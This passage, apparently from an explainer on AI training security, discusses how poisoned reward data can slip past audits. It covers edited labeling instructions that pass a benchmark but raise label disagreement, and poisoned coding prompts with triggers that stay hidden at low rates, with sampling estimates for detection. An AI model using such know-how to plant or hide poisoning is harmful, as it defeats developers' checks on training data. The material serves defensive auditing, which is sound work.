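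Those random pairs must come from the data the developer is training on. Ding and colleagues' edited instructions passed the benchmark, but auditors who checked 100 pairs from the affected harmlessness data would find about 45 disagreements with human labels instead of the usual 17. For helpfulness, they would find about 48 instead of 38. That difference could be chance, so they would need to check several hundred pairs.

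When a checking program assigns the rewards, people have to read the prompts and full responses to find poisoning, because the rewards are correct by the program's rules. In a set like Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, someone who read 150 random prompts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was poisoned, and the long trigger would probably look odd. If 200 poisoned prompts worked equally well among a million, that person would have to read about 15,000 for the same chance.
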